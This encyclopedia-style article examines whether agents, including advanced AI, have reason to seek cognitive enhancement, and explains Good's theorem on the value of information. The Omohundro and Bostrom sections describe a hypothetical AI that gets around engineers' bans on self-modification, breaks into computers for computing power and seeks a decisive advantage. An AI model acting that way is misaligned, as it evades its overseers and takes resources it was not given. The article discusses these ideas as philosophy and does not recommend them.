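# Cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal: when agents have reason to become more intelligent, rational and informed

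## The claim and the argument for it

In decision theory and the philosophy of artificial intelligence, cognitive enhancement is a proposed convergent instrumental goal, meaning that agents with very different aims would all have reason to seek it, because it helps with nearly any aim. An agent that knows more, reasons better or faster, and contradicts itself less will tend to make better decisions, which bring it closer to what it wants, whether that is curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on a beach. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the version that later critics usually start from. Both were thinking of advanced AI, but the argument covers any agent that has goals and some control over how well it thinks, and Bostrom also applied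 it to humans.

The claim is one of a family known as instrumental convergence, which also includes claims about survival, technology and the acquisition of resources. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the family as foundational to current writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The reasoning is older than the field. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds it in Kant, who on one common reading holds that limited beings have reason to want a world where people help each other, since everyone sometimes needs help, whatever their aims. It also appears in John Rawls's account of "primary goods", the things a rational person would want whatever their idea of a good life. Bostrom applied the reasoning to machines with alien aims and did not reach the comforting conclusions that Kant and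 Rawls had drawn from it.

### Goals, utility and the parts of good thinking

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. If a woman goes for a walk purely because she enjoys it, the enjoyable walk is her final goal, and staying dry and carrying an umbrella are instrumental goals. Instrumental goals depend on the facts as well as on what the agent wants. Sharadin points out that nobody has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella full of holes, or to put up a sound one if they want to get wet.

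An instrumental goal is convergent if it is useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher compared such goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly every environment, so unrelated lineages have evolved it independently. Danaher noted that Bostrom's idea is broader than Dennett's because it allows for different final goals as well as different environments.

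To say how much a means is worth, decision theorists use expected utility. This is the average value of an act's possible outcomes by the agent's own lights, weighted by their probabilities. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), writes it as a sum over all the ways the world might turn out:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W)

Here D(W) is how well the world W satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is how probable the agent thinks W is, supposing that the agent does A. Suppose the walker scores a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 in any weather, and a soaking at 0, and puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

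Suppose she sees a perfectly reliable forecast before she leaves. There is a 60 per cent chance that it predicts a dry afternoon, in which case she goes without the umbrella and scores 10. Otherwise she takes it and scores 8. Before she reads the forecast, her expected utility is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, compared with 8 if she has to decide without it. The difference of 1.2 is the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after learning something minus that of deciding without it. The value would be zero if the forecast could not change her decision about the umbrella.

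Good decisions depend on more than information. They also depend on intelligence, which in Bostrom's usage is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The walker shows intelligence if she works out, from facts she already has, that the path through the wood is sheltered, so she could leave the umbrella behind and stay dry even in rain. The value of computation is the amount by which further thinking of this kind is expected to improve a decision, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses.

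An agent can be intelligent in this sense without having sensible aims. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner.

Coherence is the consistency of an agent's beliefs with probability theory and of its preferences with one another. If the walker puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent and the chance of a dry afternoon at 70 per cent, her beliefs are incoherent, since the two should add up to 100 per cent. Her preferences are incoherent if she prefers an umbrella to a raincoat, a raincoat to nothing and nothing to an umbrella. Incoherence need not do harm in a given case. Even at a 70 per cent chance of dry weather, the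 walk without an umbrella scores only 7, which is less than the walk with one, so she still rightly takes the umbrella.

Cognitive enhancement is any change that improves an agent's decisions by giving it more information, more or faster computation, better methods of reasoning, or greater coherence.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In a paper published in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008, Omohundro argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He says that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have a number of "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The first drives he describes are those of goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He relies on a definition from his 2007 talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*,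 which describes a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to get better.

His running example is a robot whose goal is to win at chess. In a ten-minute talk about the paper, published as a transcript under the same title (Omohundro 2009), he called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system works inside. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software and hardware. These changes have longer-lasting effects than ordinary actions. A more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning gives the robot "better performance forever", while a good move helps in only one game.

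Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, made the same point by comparing effort with benefit. The robot has to discover and install a better search algorithm only once but benefits from it for the rest of its working life, so it gains more the sooner it makes the improvement. The size of the gain depends on how much chess the robot has left to play, so an improvement that takes a month to make is of little use to a robot with one game left.

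Self-modification is both attractive and dangerous to an agent because its effects are permanent. If the robot slightly alters what it wants while rewriting itself, then by its present standards it may play badly, or do something other than play, for the rest of its future. Omohundro concluded that such systems would deliberate carefully before changing themselves, study their own workings in detail, and try to state their goals explicitly so that later versions would still pursue those goals.

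He also thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement altogether. If engineers deny the robot access to its own code, it might get around this by building a separate agent to do the improved thinking or by running an interpreter on top of its old program. In support, he mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was then worth $8 billion. That figure shows people will pay to become better at things, but it is poor evidence about agents whose aims and trade-offs are nothing like ours.

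The word "drive" suggests compulsion, and in the talk Omohundro described self-improvement as "in some sense a force of nature". He was more careful in a magazine article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, where he called the drives economic, meaning that a system does not have to obey them but is worse off if it does not. On that reading, a drive is a standing reason, and the agent may have better reasons for doing something else.

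### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom arrived at the same idea by asking how anyone could predict the behaviour of a very intelligent agent. He had argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goal from its intelligence. Bostrom offered three ways to predict its behaviour anyway. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or it may have inherited its motives from a human, as an emulation of a human brain might. The third way works without knowing the goal, because some intermediate objectives help with almost any goal, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that they do.

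Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states this last thought in two parts. The first is that several instrumental values, once attained, would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many different goals and in many different circumstances. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these values. Much of the later dispute is about whether the first part implies the second.

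Bostrom preferred "instrumental value" to Omohundro's "drive", which he thought short and evocative but misleading. Human drives such as hunger tug at us, and we sometimes resist them through willpower, but an agent can see that something is useful without any such struggle. Bostrom pointed out that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. Failing to file brings trouble that gets in the way of many other things people want.

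He wrote that becoming more rational and intelligent "will tend to improve an agent's decision-making", which gives it a better chance of reaching its final goals. He therefore expected many types of intelligent agent to have cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal and, for similar reasons, to tend to value many kinds of information. The words "tend to" matter in both claims because most of the text that follows describes exceptions.

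Some enhancements do nothing for the agent. Information that will never affect a decision has no instrumental value. If an agent's beliefs are incoherent, a bookmaker can arrange a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs incoherent and may save itself effort. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge or intelligence of its own. Intelligence also takes time, effort, storage and processing, which may lead an agent to prefer less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent might also have a final goal of being ignorant of something. And where other agents can see into its mind, or care about what it knows, it may do better by committing itself in advance, sending the right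 signal, or pleasing them than by knowing more. Bostrom thought that all of these reasons often apply to human beings.

He contrasted these exceptions with the case of an agent whose final goals are fairly unbounded, so that there is always more to achieve, and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future to its liking. "At least in this special case", he wrote, a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. His claim about agents in general is much milder.

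### What an agent can do to think better

"Cognitive enhancement" covers activities that differ considerably in the resources they take and the risks they carry. Gathering information often takes the fewest resources, as when the walker gets her forecast or the chess robot reads chess books or hires a tutor. An agent can also think longer about a decision. Neither activity changes much about the agent except what it knows.

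Better methods have a more lasting effect. The walker might learn to read the clouds, and Omohundro's robot would improve its search algorithms to examine more positions with the same hardware. A software agent might instead get more computing power. The robot could buy computing time or break into other people's computers. Bostrom lists faster algorithms under technology and extra computing power under resources, so the boundary between cognitive enhancement and the other convergent goals depends partly on how one classifies these steps.

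The most drastic steps alter or replace the agent itself. In Omohundro's account, systems would eventually redesign themselves completely to make better use of what they have, removing any irrationality they found. An agent could also build a more capable successor or helper to pursue the same goal, without changing itself. The nearest human equivalents are perhaps getting a long education and hiring somebody brighter. These steps raise a pressing question about whether the improved agent will still want the same things, which is hardly a concern when an agent only gathers information, such as by reading a weather forecast.

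*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* similarly sorts the ways a machine could improve itself into better hardware, learning, rewriting code, changing the goal system and acquiring outside resources. According to one of its headings, an AI would improve its ability to reach its own goals, not general intelligence as such, which agrees with Bostrom's exceptions. Likewise, the walker has no reason to learn Portuguese grammar for her walk, even if it might sharpen her mind in other ways.

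### The argument in steps

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom set the argument out premise by premise. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Cognitive enhancement improves an agent's decisions.
2. Better decisions make an agent more likely to reach its final goals, for most final goals and in most situations.
3. So enhanced cognition would be instrumentally valuable to most agents. (From 1 and 2.)
4. A sufficiently capable agent recognises this.
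5. For most such agents, the expected gain from seeking enhancement exceeds the costs, the risks, and what the agent could have achieved by the best alternative use of its effort.
6. So most sufficiently capable agents will seek cognitive enhancement. (From 3, 4 and 5.)

Step 3, the instrumental value claim, is that enhanced cognition would help most agents reach their goals. Step 6, the pursuit claim, is that most agents would choose to seek it. Whether each premise is true depends on different questions, which are discussed in later sections.

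| Step | Question on which it turns | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can free information make decisions worse? | Why free information never lowers expected utility |
| 1 | Does it pay to become more coherent? | Whether an agent has reason to remove its own inconsistencies |
| 2 | Are some agents better off knowing or reasoning less? | When ignorance or irrationality serves an agent's goals |
| 5 | When does thinking cost more than it gains? | When further thinking is worth its cost |
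| 5 | How much future use does an improvement need? | How deadlines and the size of a goal set the value of lasting improvement |
| 5 | Could the improved agent turn against the original goal? | The risk that an improved agent will want something else |
| 6 | How likely is pursuit if nobody knows the goal? | What can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown |
| 4 and 6 | Do real systems see the use of enhancement, and seek it? | Whether existing AI systems seek to improve their own abilities |

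Premise 1 is true by definition, because a change that did not improve decisions would not count as cognitive enhancement. The substantive question is whether the things people ordinarily have in mind, such as more facts, more thought and greater consistency, do improve decisions. Gallow warns of a similar problem in arguments about power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then power is useful to everybody. But cost-free birthday candles are also useful to everybody, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to have them.

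Premise 4 excludes many systems that play chess very well. *The fantasies around basic AI drives*, a 2018 essay by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search. Breaking into a computer is not a move in chess, so the program would never consider it, however much computing power it had. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's robot, however, is stipulated to have a model of the world that includes its own hardware, other computers and human beings, and for such a system, improving its algorithm is another way to win games. The essay also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space. The objection establishes that skill at a task is not enough for premise 4, and that the agent must also be able to represent itself as something it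 could improve.

### Having and seeking

Most recent criticism of the argument concerns the step from 3 to 6. Gallow separates the two halves of Bostrom's sentence and denies that the first implies the second. He remarks that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to acquire, and he might fail anyway. The same applies to enhancement. Suppose an agent's only goal is to fetch somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Greater intelligence would do the agent no harm if it took no time or effort to acquire, but stopping to acquire it would delay the milk.

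The walker is in the same position on a smaller scale. Her forecast is worth 1.2 points to her. If she can read it on her phone without losing any points, she should. But if she must walk across the village to ask a neighbour, and the errand makes her afternoon 2 points worse, she should take the umbrella and go without the forecast. The forecast is equally informative in both cases, and the instrumental value claim is true of it in both.

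Sharadin reaches a related point by asking what it means for an act to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the act raises the probability of success, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin finds counterexamples to each of several candidate baselines and concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. For example, studying chess openings promotes winning compared with staring at the wall, but may not compared with sleeping before the match. Premise 5 therefore has to mention the best alternative use of the agent's effort, and a list of the benefits of enhancement cannot establish the premise.

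Some people replied to Gallow that the downsides would be much smaller for a superintelligence than for us, so it would be more willing to accept them. He answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, and that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should not make armchair claims about what an alien mind does not want. This answer is only partly convincing. An agent that can improve itself with an hour of computing gives up less time for other things than one that needs a year, and that saving is real for a great many goals. But speed does not make the change more acceptable to an agent that objects to the change itself, nor does it lessen the harm of a mistake that leaves the improved agent with different goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) bases its case against the pursuit claim on this last risk.

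David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction as Gallow, calling the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He notes that several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

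Thorstad doubts the inference because agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, in the case of self-preservation, that what is conducive to one of an agent's goals need not be conducive to its goals as a whole, so we cannot infer whether the agent will pursue it without knowing what other goals it has and how much weight they carry. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which counts intelligence among the supposedly convergent goals, similarly objects that these scenarios imagine an agent as a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals.

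The bank robbery is a stronger objection to some convergent goals than to others. Robbery inherently conflicts with the thief's other values, as seizing power over people would for many agents, but reading a forecast or thinking for another minute does not. With these modest kinds of enhancement, the agent's other goals mostly just compete for its time. They may even strengthen the case for enhancement, since a better-informed agent can serve several goals at once. The objection is stronger against larger kinds of enhancement, such as breaking into computers to get more processing power, or a redesign that puts everything the agent cares about at risk.

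Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit leaves open how much of a thing agents will pursue. Most people seek some money, and very few seek all of it. The claim that agents will pursue cognitive enhancement is incomplete in the same way. An agent that glances at the sky before going out and one that converts its surroundings into computers are both trying to make better decisions. Premise 5 may hold for the first step an agent could take and fail for the tenth. How far an agent would go depends on what it must give up for each further improvement and what it still has to gain. The simplest case is a piece of information that the agent can get without giving anything up.

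## Why free information never lowers expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by taking in free information before it decides. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, and philosophers usually call the result Good's theorem. The theorem supports the first premise of the argument for cognitive enhancement because the proof works for any final goal.

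Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. In his example, somebody is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. On the view he was attacking, the probability that Eclipse will win given only the jockey's name is just as correct as the probability given everything the bettor knows. Anyone would rather bet using the second probability, and Ayer thought the view could not explain why. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to win at least as much as one who uses less.

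Others had reached the result earlier. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof that was later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

### The bet on Eclipse

Suppose the horse Eclipse has only one rival in a race and a 60 per cent chance of winning. A bettor guesses the winner without staking anything, and she scores 10 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Without further information, she should name Eclipse, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for naming the rival. If she could learn the result before guessing, she would be certain to score 10, so perfect information would raise her expected utility from 6 to 10.

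A tipster who is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever horse is going to win, is worth less than a perfectly reliable one. He will name Eclipse with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and when he does, Eclipse's chance of winning rises from 60 per cent to 0.48/0.56, or about 86 per cent. When he names the rival, the rival's chance rises from 40 per cent to 0.32/0.44, or about 73 per cent. The bettor should therefore follow the tip in both cases. She will then win 80 per cent of the time, which raises the value of the decision from 6 to 8 and makes the tip worth 2.

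A tipster who is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her. If he names Eclipse, she bets on Eclipse, as she would have anyway. If he names the rival, the two horses' chances become equal, so she has no reason to switch. His tip carries information, since it changes her probabilities, but it never improves her choice, which is worth 6 with or without him. Above 60 per cent, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.1. A tipster who is right only 20 per cent of the time is as useful as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, provided she knows his accuracy, because she can bet against him.

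### The proof

The table splits each bet's expected utility by which horse the 80 per cent tipster names. Each entry is 10 times the probability that he names that horse and the bet wins.

| | Bet on Eclipse | Bet on the rival | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| He names Eclipse | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| He names the rival | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Without the tip, the bettor has to choose one column and accept both of its entries, but with it she can choose the larger entry in each row. The largest entry in a row is at least as large as the entry in any given column, so the total of her row-by-row choices is at least as large as any column's total. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) uses the same comparison to prove the case of perfect information in one line.

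Good's version covers any number of hypotheses H_i, findings E_k and acts A_j. If u_ij is the utility of act A_j when hypothesis H_i is true, then

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij ≥ max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

The left side is the expected utility of learning which E_k is true and then choosing the best act. The right side is the expected utility of choosing the best act now. The two sides differ only in whether the agent chooses its act separately for each finding or once for all of them.

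The result is easier to see in terms of policies, which are rules for what to do after each finding. The tip gives the bettor four policies. She can always name Eclipse (worth 6), always name the rival (4), follow the tipster (8) or go against him (2). The first two amount to ignoring him, and they are the only ones she had before he spoke. Since she can still use them, the best of the four cannot be worth less than the better of those two.

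Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, also describes learning as gaining options, and concludes that evidence has no value to an agent that already has every option it would add. If the bettor could tell the bookmaker to enter whichever horse the tipster names, her decision would be worth 8 before she heard the tip. This is one way to understand Bostrom's remark that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

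Learning is strictly better than not learning if there is some chance that it would leave the agent's original choice no longer among the best. The 60 per cent tipster fails this test because his tip would at worst leave a bet on Eclipse tied for best. Good also applied the theorem to evidence that an agent already has. He treated looking something up in a record as another observation, worth making if it is almost free.

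### Expected and actual benefit

True information sometimes leads to worse decisions. Pettigrew imagines a person who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns, correctly, that it is not raining. The average for going out rises to 10, so she goes out. In fact it is windy, and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had if she had learned nothing.

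She was still right to find out whether it was raining. Before she knew, checking first had three equally likely outcomes, worth 14, 6 and 8, for an average of about 9.3.

The bettor takes a similar gamble with the 80 per cent tipster. He has a 56 per cent chance of naming Eclipse, which makes no difference to her bet. He has a 32 per cent chance of rightly naming the rival, which wins her 10 that she would have missed, and a 12 per cent chance of wrongly naming the rival, which loses her 10 that she would have won. Her expected gain is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.

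These expectations depend on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the bettor believes that the tipster is right 80 per cent of the time when in fact he tosses a coin, following him will win her an average of 5, less than the 6 she would get by ignoring him. In one of her two arguments, Hosiasson addressed this problem by considering a long series of bets and assuming that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events. On that assumption, a bettor with more information will in fact win at least as much over the series. Without that assumption, the theorem gives an agent a reason to seek information it believes to be reliable, but whether the information helps depends on how well the agent judges its sources.

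### Choosing between sources

An agent that cannot consult every source needs to know which is worth most. Sometimes one source provides everything that another does and more. For example, one might give the temperatures in both Baltimore and Boston, and the other only Baltimore's. Hosiasson's result implies that knowing both temperatures is worth at least as much as knowing only Baltimore's, whatever the decision. The statistician David Blackwell found the corresponding rule for noisy sources in the early 1950s.

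Blackwell's rule relies on the idea of a garbling. One source is a garbling of another if, as *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) explains it, we can replicate the first by "adding noise" to the second. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the formal definition. Let σ(d | s) be the probability that the original source produces signal d when the state of the world is s. The other source, σ', is a garbling of σ if there are fixed probabilities κ(d, d') of replacing signal d with signal d' such that, in every state,

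σ'(d' | s) = Σ_d κ(d, d') σ(d | s)

The replacement probabilities do not depend on s, so whoever adds the noise needs to know nothing about the world beyond the original signal. For example, suppose an assistant passes on the 80 per cent tipster's tips but reverses one in three at random. The bettor then hears the right horse with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The 60 per cent tip is therefore a garbling of the 80 per cent tip.

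Blackwell proved that one information source is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The "if" part is easy, because anyone with the first source can garble its signals themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the second.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the more surprising "only if" part by comparing the patterns of behaviour that each source allows, where a pattern specifies how often the agent performs each act in each state. If σ' is not a garbling of σ, then σ' allows some pattern that σ does not. The patterns that σ allows form a convex set, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of them, so a flat surface can separate this set from the extra pattern. The numbers that define the surface can serve as payoffs, and an agent facing those payoffs would do strictly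 better with σ' than with σ.

Two more tipsters show how easily this happens. Adams always names Eclipse when Eclipse will win, but he names the rival only half the time when the rival will win. Brown always names the rival when the rival will win, but he names Eclipse only half the time when Eclipse will win. The table gives the bettor's expected utility if she hears from one of them and then bets as well as she can.

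| Payoffs | No tip | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for either horse | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 for Eclipse, 20 for the rival | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Both men help the bettor at both sets of payoffs, but she should prefer Adams at the first set and Brown at the second. Neither man's tips are a garbling of the other's. Most pairs of sources are like this, so the Blackwell ordering leaves many pairs unranked. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) describes the ordering as a partial order.

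This limits what we can predict about an agent whose goals we do not know. By Good's theorem, it has a reason to accept any free information, but if it can have only one of two sources, we usually cannot tell which it will prefer. In some cases we can. Poh and Horvitz show that if rain affects the race only through the state of the ground, perfect knowledge of the ground is worth at least as much as perfect knowledge of the rainfall, whatever the payoffs, provided the agent's acts do not influence either.

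### What the theorem assumes

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* notes that Good's conclusion is "clearly false" if stated without qualification. The proof's main assumptions are as follows.

| Assumption | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| The information costs nothing | The tipster charges a fee, or the race starts while he is talking |
| The agent places no final value on knowing or not knowing | The bettor enjoys the suspense |
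| Neither learning nor acting changes the facts on which the outcome depends | The bookmaker sees her talking to the tipster and nobbles a horse |
| The agent updates by conditionalization on evidence of the right kind | She takes the tip at face value when she ought to ask why he gave it |
| The agent trusts the choices it will make after learning | The tipster only talks over several drinks |

Costs are the easiest to allow for, since we can subtract them, as with the walker's errand to her neighbour. The bettor should buy the 80 per cent tip at any price below 2. Thinking about information once it has arrived also takes time and effort, which Good's theorem leaves out.

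Bostrom notes that the value of information is "never negative" in the formal model, but that the model excludes two of his exceptions: agents that care about knowing or not knowing for its own sake, and agents that can see into one another's minds. The theorem can accommodate a bettor who enjoys suspense only if we count the lost suspense as a disutility of acquiring the information, which is then no longer free.

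The third assumption is that the probability of each state of the world is the same whichever act the agent chooses. It comes from Savage's version of decision theory, which Good used. This excludes cases in which other people respond to what the agent knows, as well as Newcomb's problem and similar problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about a state the agent cannot affect. Pettigrew reports a proof by Michael Nielsen that the theorem still holds in a certain form of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they indicate about the world.

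Conditionalization means that after learning E, the agent gives any hypothesis H the probability it previously gave H on the supposition that E is true. Good's proof also requires that the possible findings form a partition, so that exactly one is true in each possible situation. Ordinary evidence often doesn't meet this requirement. Pettigrew gives the example of a man with a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre, each with probability one third. If you ask about the colour, he will answer "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can then accept a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, or decline it and get 0.

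Every answer he might give is true. Before asking, you would decline the gamble, since its expected utility is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1/3. But if you conditionalize on the words alone, either answer raises your probability for teal to one half, and the gamble then seems to have an expected utility of 0.5. You would accept it whatever he said, so by your current probabilities, asking the question lowers your expected utility by 1/3.

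You could avoid the mistake by conditionalizing on the fact that he gave that answer. You would then infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, because he gives that answer only when it is. You would decline the gamble on hearing that answer and accept it otherwise, for an expected utility of (−2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and the question would be worth asking.

An agent cannot always do this, because it may not know exactly what evidence it has. Timothy Williamson's example is an unmarked clock with a single hand, which you can read only to within an hour either way. If the hand points to 2, you learn only that it points to 1, 2 or 3, so you become twice as confident that the hour is odd as that it is even. Whatever the hour, you become more confident of the wrong answer, so if you look at the clock before betting on odd or even, you will always bet wrongly. Looking would still help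 you bet on whether the hand is between 1 and 6 or between 7 and 12. Philosophers disagree about whether you could correct for your eyesight as the person asking about the handkerchief can correct for the answers.

The last assumption is that the agent trusts its future self. Somebody who expects to take a hallucinogenic drug would not want to leave a decision until afterwards, even if their beliefs were certain to change. Kevin Dorst and colleagues identified the level of trust the theorem needs, which they called Total Trust. For example, if you suppose that after learning you will expect at least 5 millimetres of rain in Santiago next May, then on that supposition you should now expect at least 5 millimetres too. If this holds for every uncertain quantity and every threshold, free learning never lowers expected utility. If it fails for any of them, there is some decision that you would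 rather make without learning.

Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent is uncertain which decision it will face, provided that it also updates on discovering which decision it is. This makes the result useful for an agent that gathers information with no particular purpose in mind.

### When probabilities are imprecise

Good's bettor has an exact probability for every hypothesis, but real agents often have evidence that supports only a range of probabilities. In a well-known example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet that the ball drawn will be yellow or black has a chance of exactly two thirds of winning, while the chance for a bet on yellow or red could be anywhere from one third to one.

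A cautious agent might use a rule called Γ-maximin, which judges each act by its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities that fit the evidence. Given a choice between betting on yellow or black and betting on yellow or red, it would bet on yellow or black, which guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning. Now suppose that it will learn whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, red has a chance of at least one third, while the urn may contain no black balls, so the agent switches to the bet on yellow or red. The bets differ only in this case, so finding out first has the same result as betting on yellow or red from the start. Before learning anything, the agent judges that this bet guarantees only a one-third chance of winning, so it would pay not to find out whether the ball is yellow.

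Pettigrew explains the failure by Savage's sure-thing principle, which expected utility theory satisfies and Γ-maximin violates. According to this principle, if you would prefer one option whether you learned that something is true or learned that it is false, you should prefer that option already. Whatever the answer to a question turns out to be, an expected utility maximiser will be content to have learned it, so by this principle it should want to learn it. Ellsberg found that people's choices often violate the principle, and many philosophers hesitate to call those choices irrational. The theorem also fails in theories that allow stronger aversion to risk than expected utility theory does, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.

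In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) finds that the value of information cannot be negative for an agent that uses Γ-maximin if the agent can choose among policies in advance, including the policies of doing the same thing whatever it learns. If it must respond to the information, the value can be negative.

His example has an observed signal and a hidden factor, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent does not know whether the two always match or always differ. One act always yields 0, while the other gains 1 if signal and factor match and loses 1 if they differ. The agent can guarantee itself 0 by always choosing the safe act. If it must choose a different act for each signal, it will take the risky act half the time and, in the worst case, lose 1 each time. The guaranteed value is then −1/2, so the free signal has made the agent worse off.

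This result clarifies what it means for an agent to always be able to ignore what it learns. In Ellsberg's urn, betting on yellow or black whatever it learns guarantees the agent a two-thirds chance of winning, so an agent that could bind itself to this policy would lose nothing by learning. But once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers the other bet under its own rule. An expected utility maximiser does not need to bind itself, because the policy that looks best beforehand still looks best after each finding. A government agency deciding which medical research to fund can usually avoid acting on inconclusive results, and Iskandar concludes that the guarantee holds in that case.

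Even where information cannot do harm, imprecise probabilities make it hard to say how much it is worth. In a model of treatments for the side effects of chemotherapy, Iskandar calculated that perfect information was worth about £329 per patient on one reasonable set of probabilities, and between £84 and £514 across all the probabilities he allowed.

### Learning what one values

Good's theorem assumes that the agent's values are settled and that it is uncertain only about the facts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that is unsure what it wants. They model reflection as splitting an option into more specific versions that the agent had not distinguished before. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over how to divide it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds,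 and the baker realises that he wants the rind. They can now see that the option "divide the orange" includes a version that gives each of them everything they care about.

For a single agent, the theorem is that refining the best current option has strictly positive expected value if two conditions hold. First, the agent's present valuation of the option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection. Second, there is some chance that more specific versions of the option will differ in value.

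Suppose an option is worth 6 because it could turn out in two equally likely ways, one worth 8 and the other worth 4, and the agent has not yet worked out what distinguishes them. If the agent works this out by reflecting and can then choose between them, it can get 8 instead of accepting the average, which is still 6.

London and Mohseni also show that refinement can help where Good's theorem gives no guarantee, such as in a game between two players. Suppose one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player refines an option, the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero, as long as both players think the refinement might reveal something that suits them both. This doesn't happen in chess or poker, because the rules guarantee that one player's gain is the other's loss.

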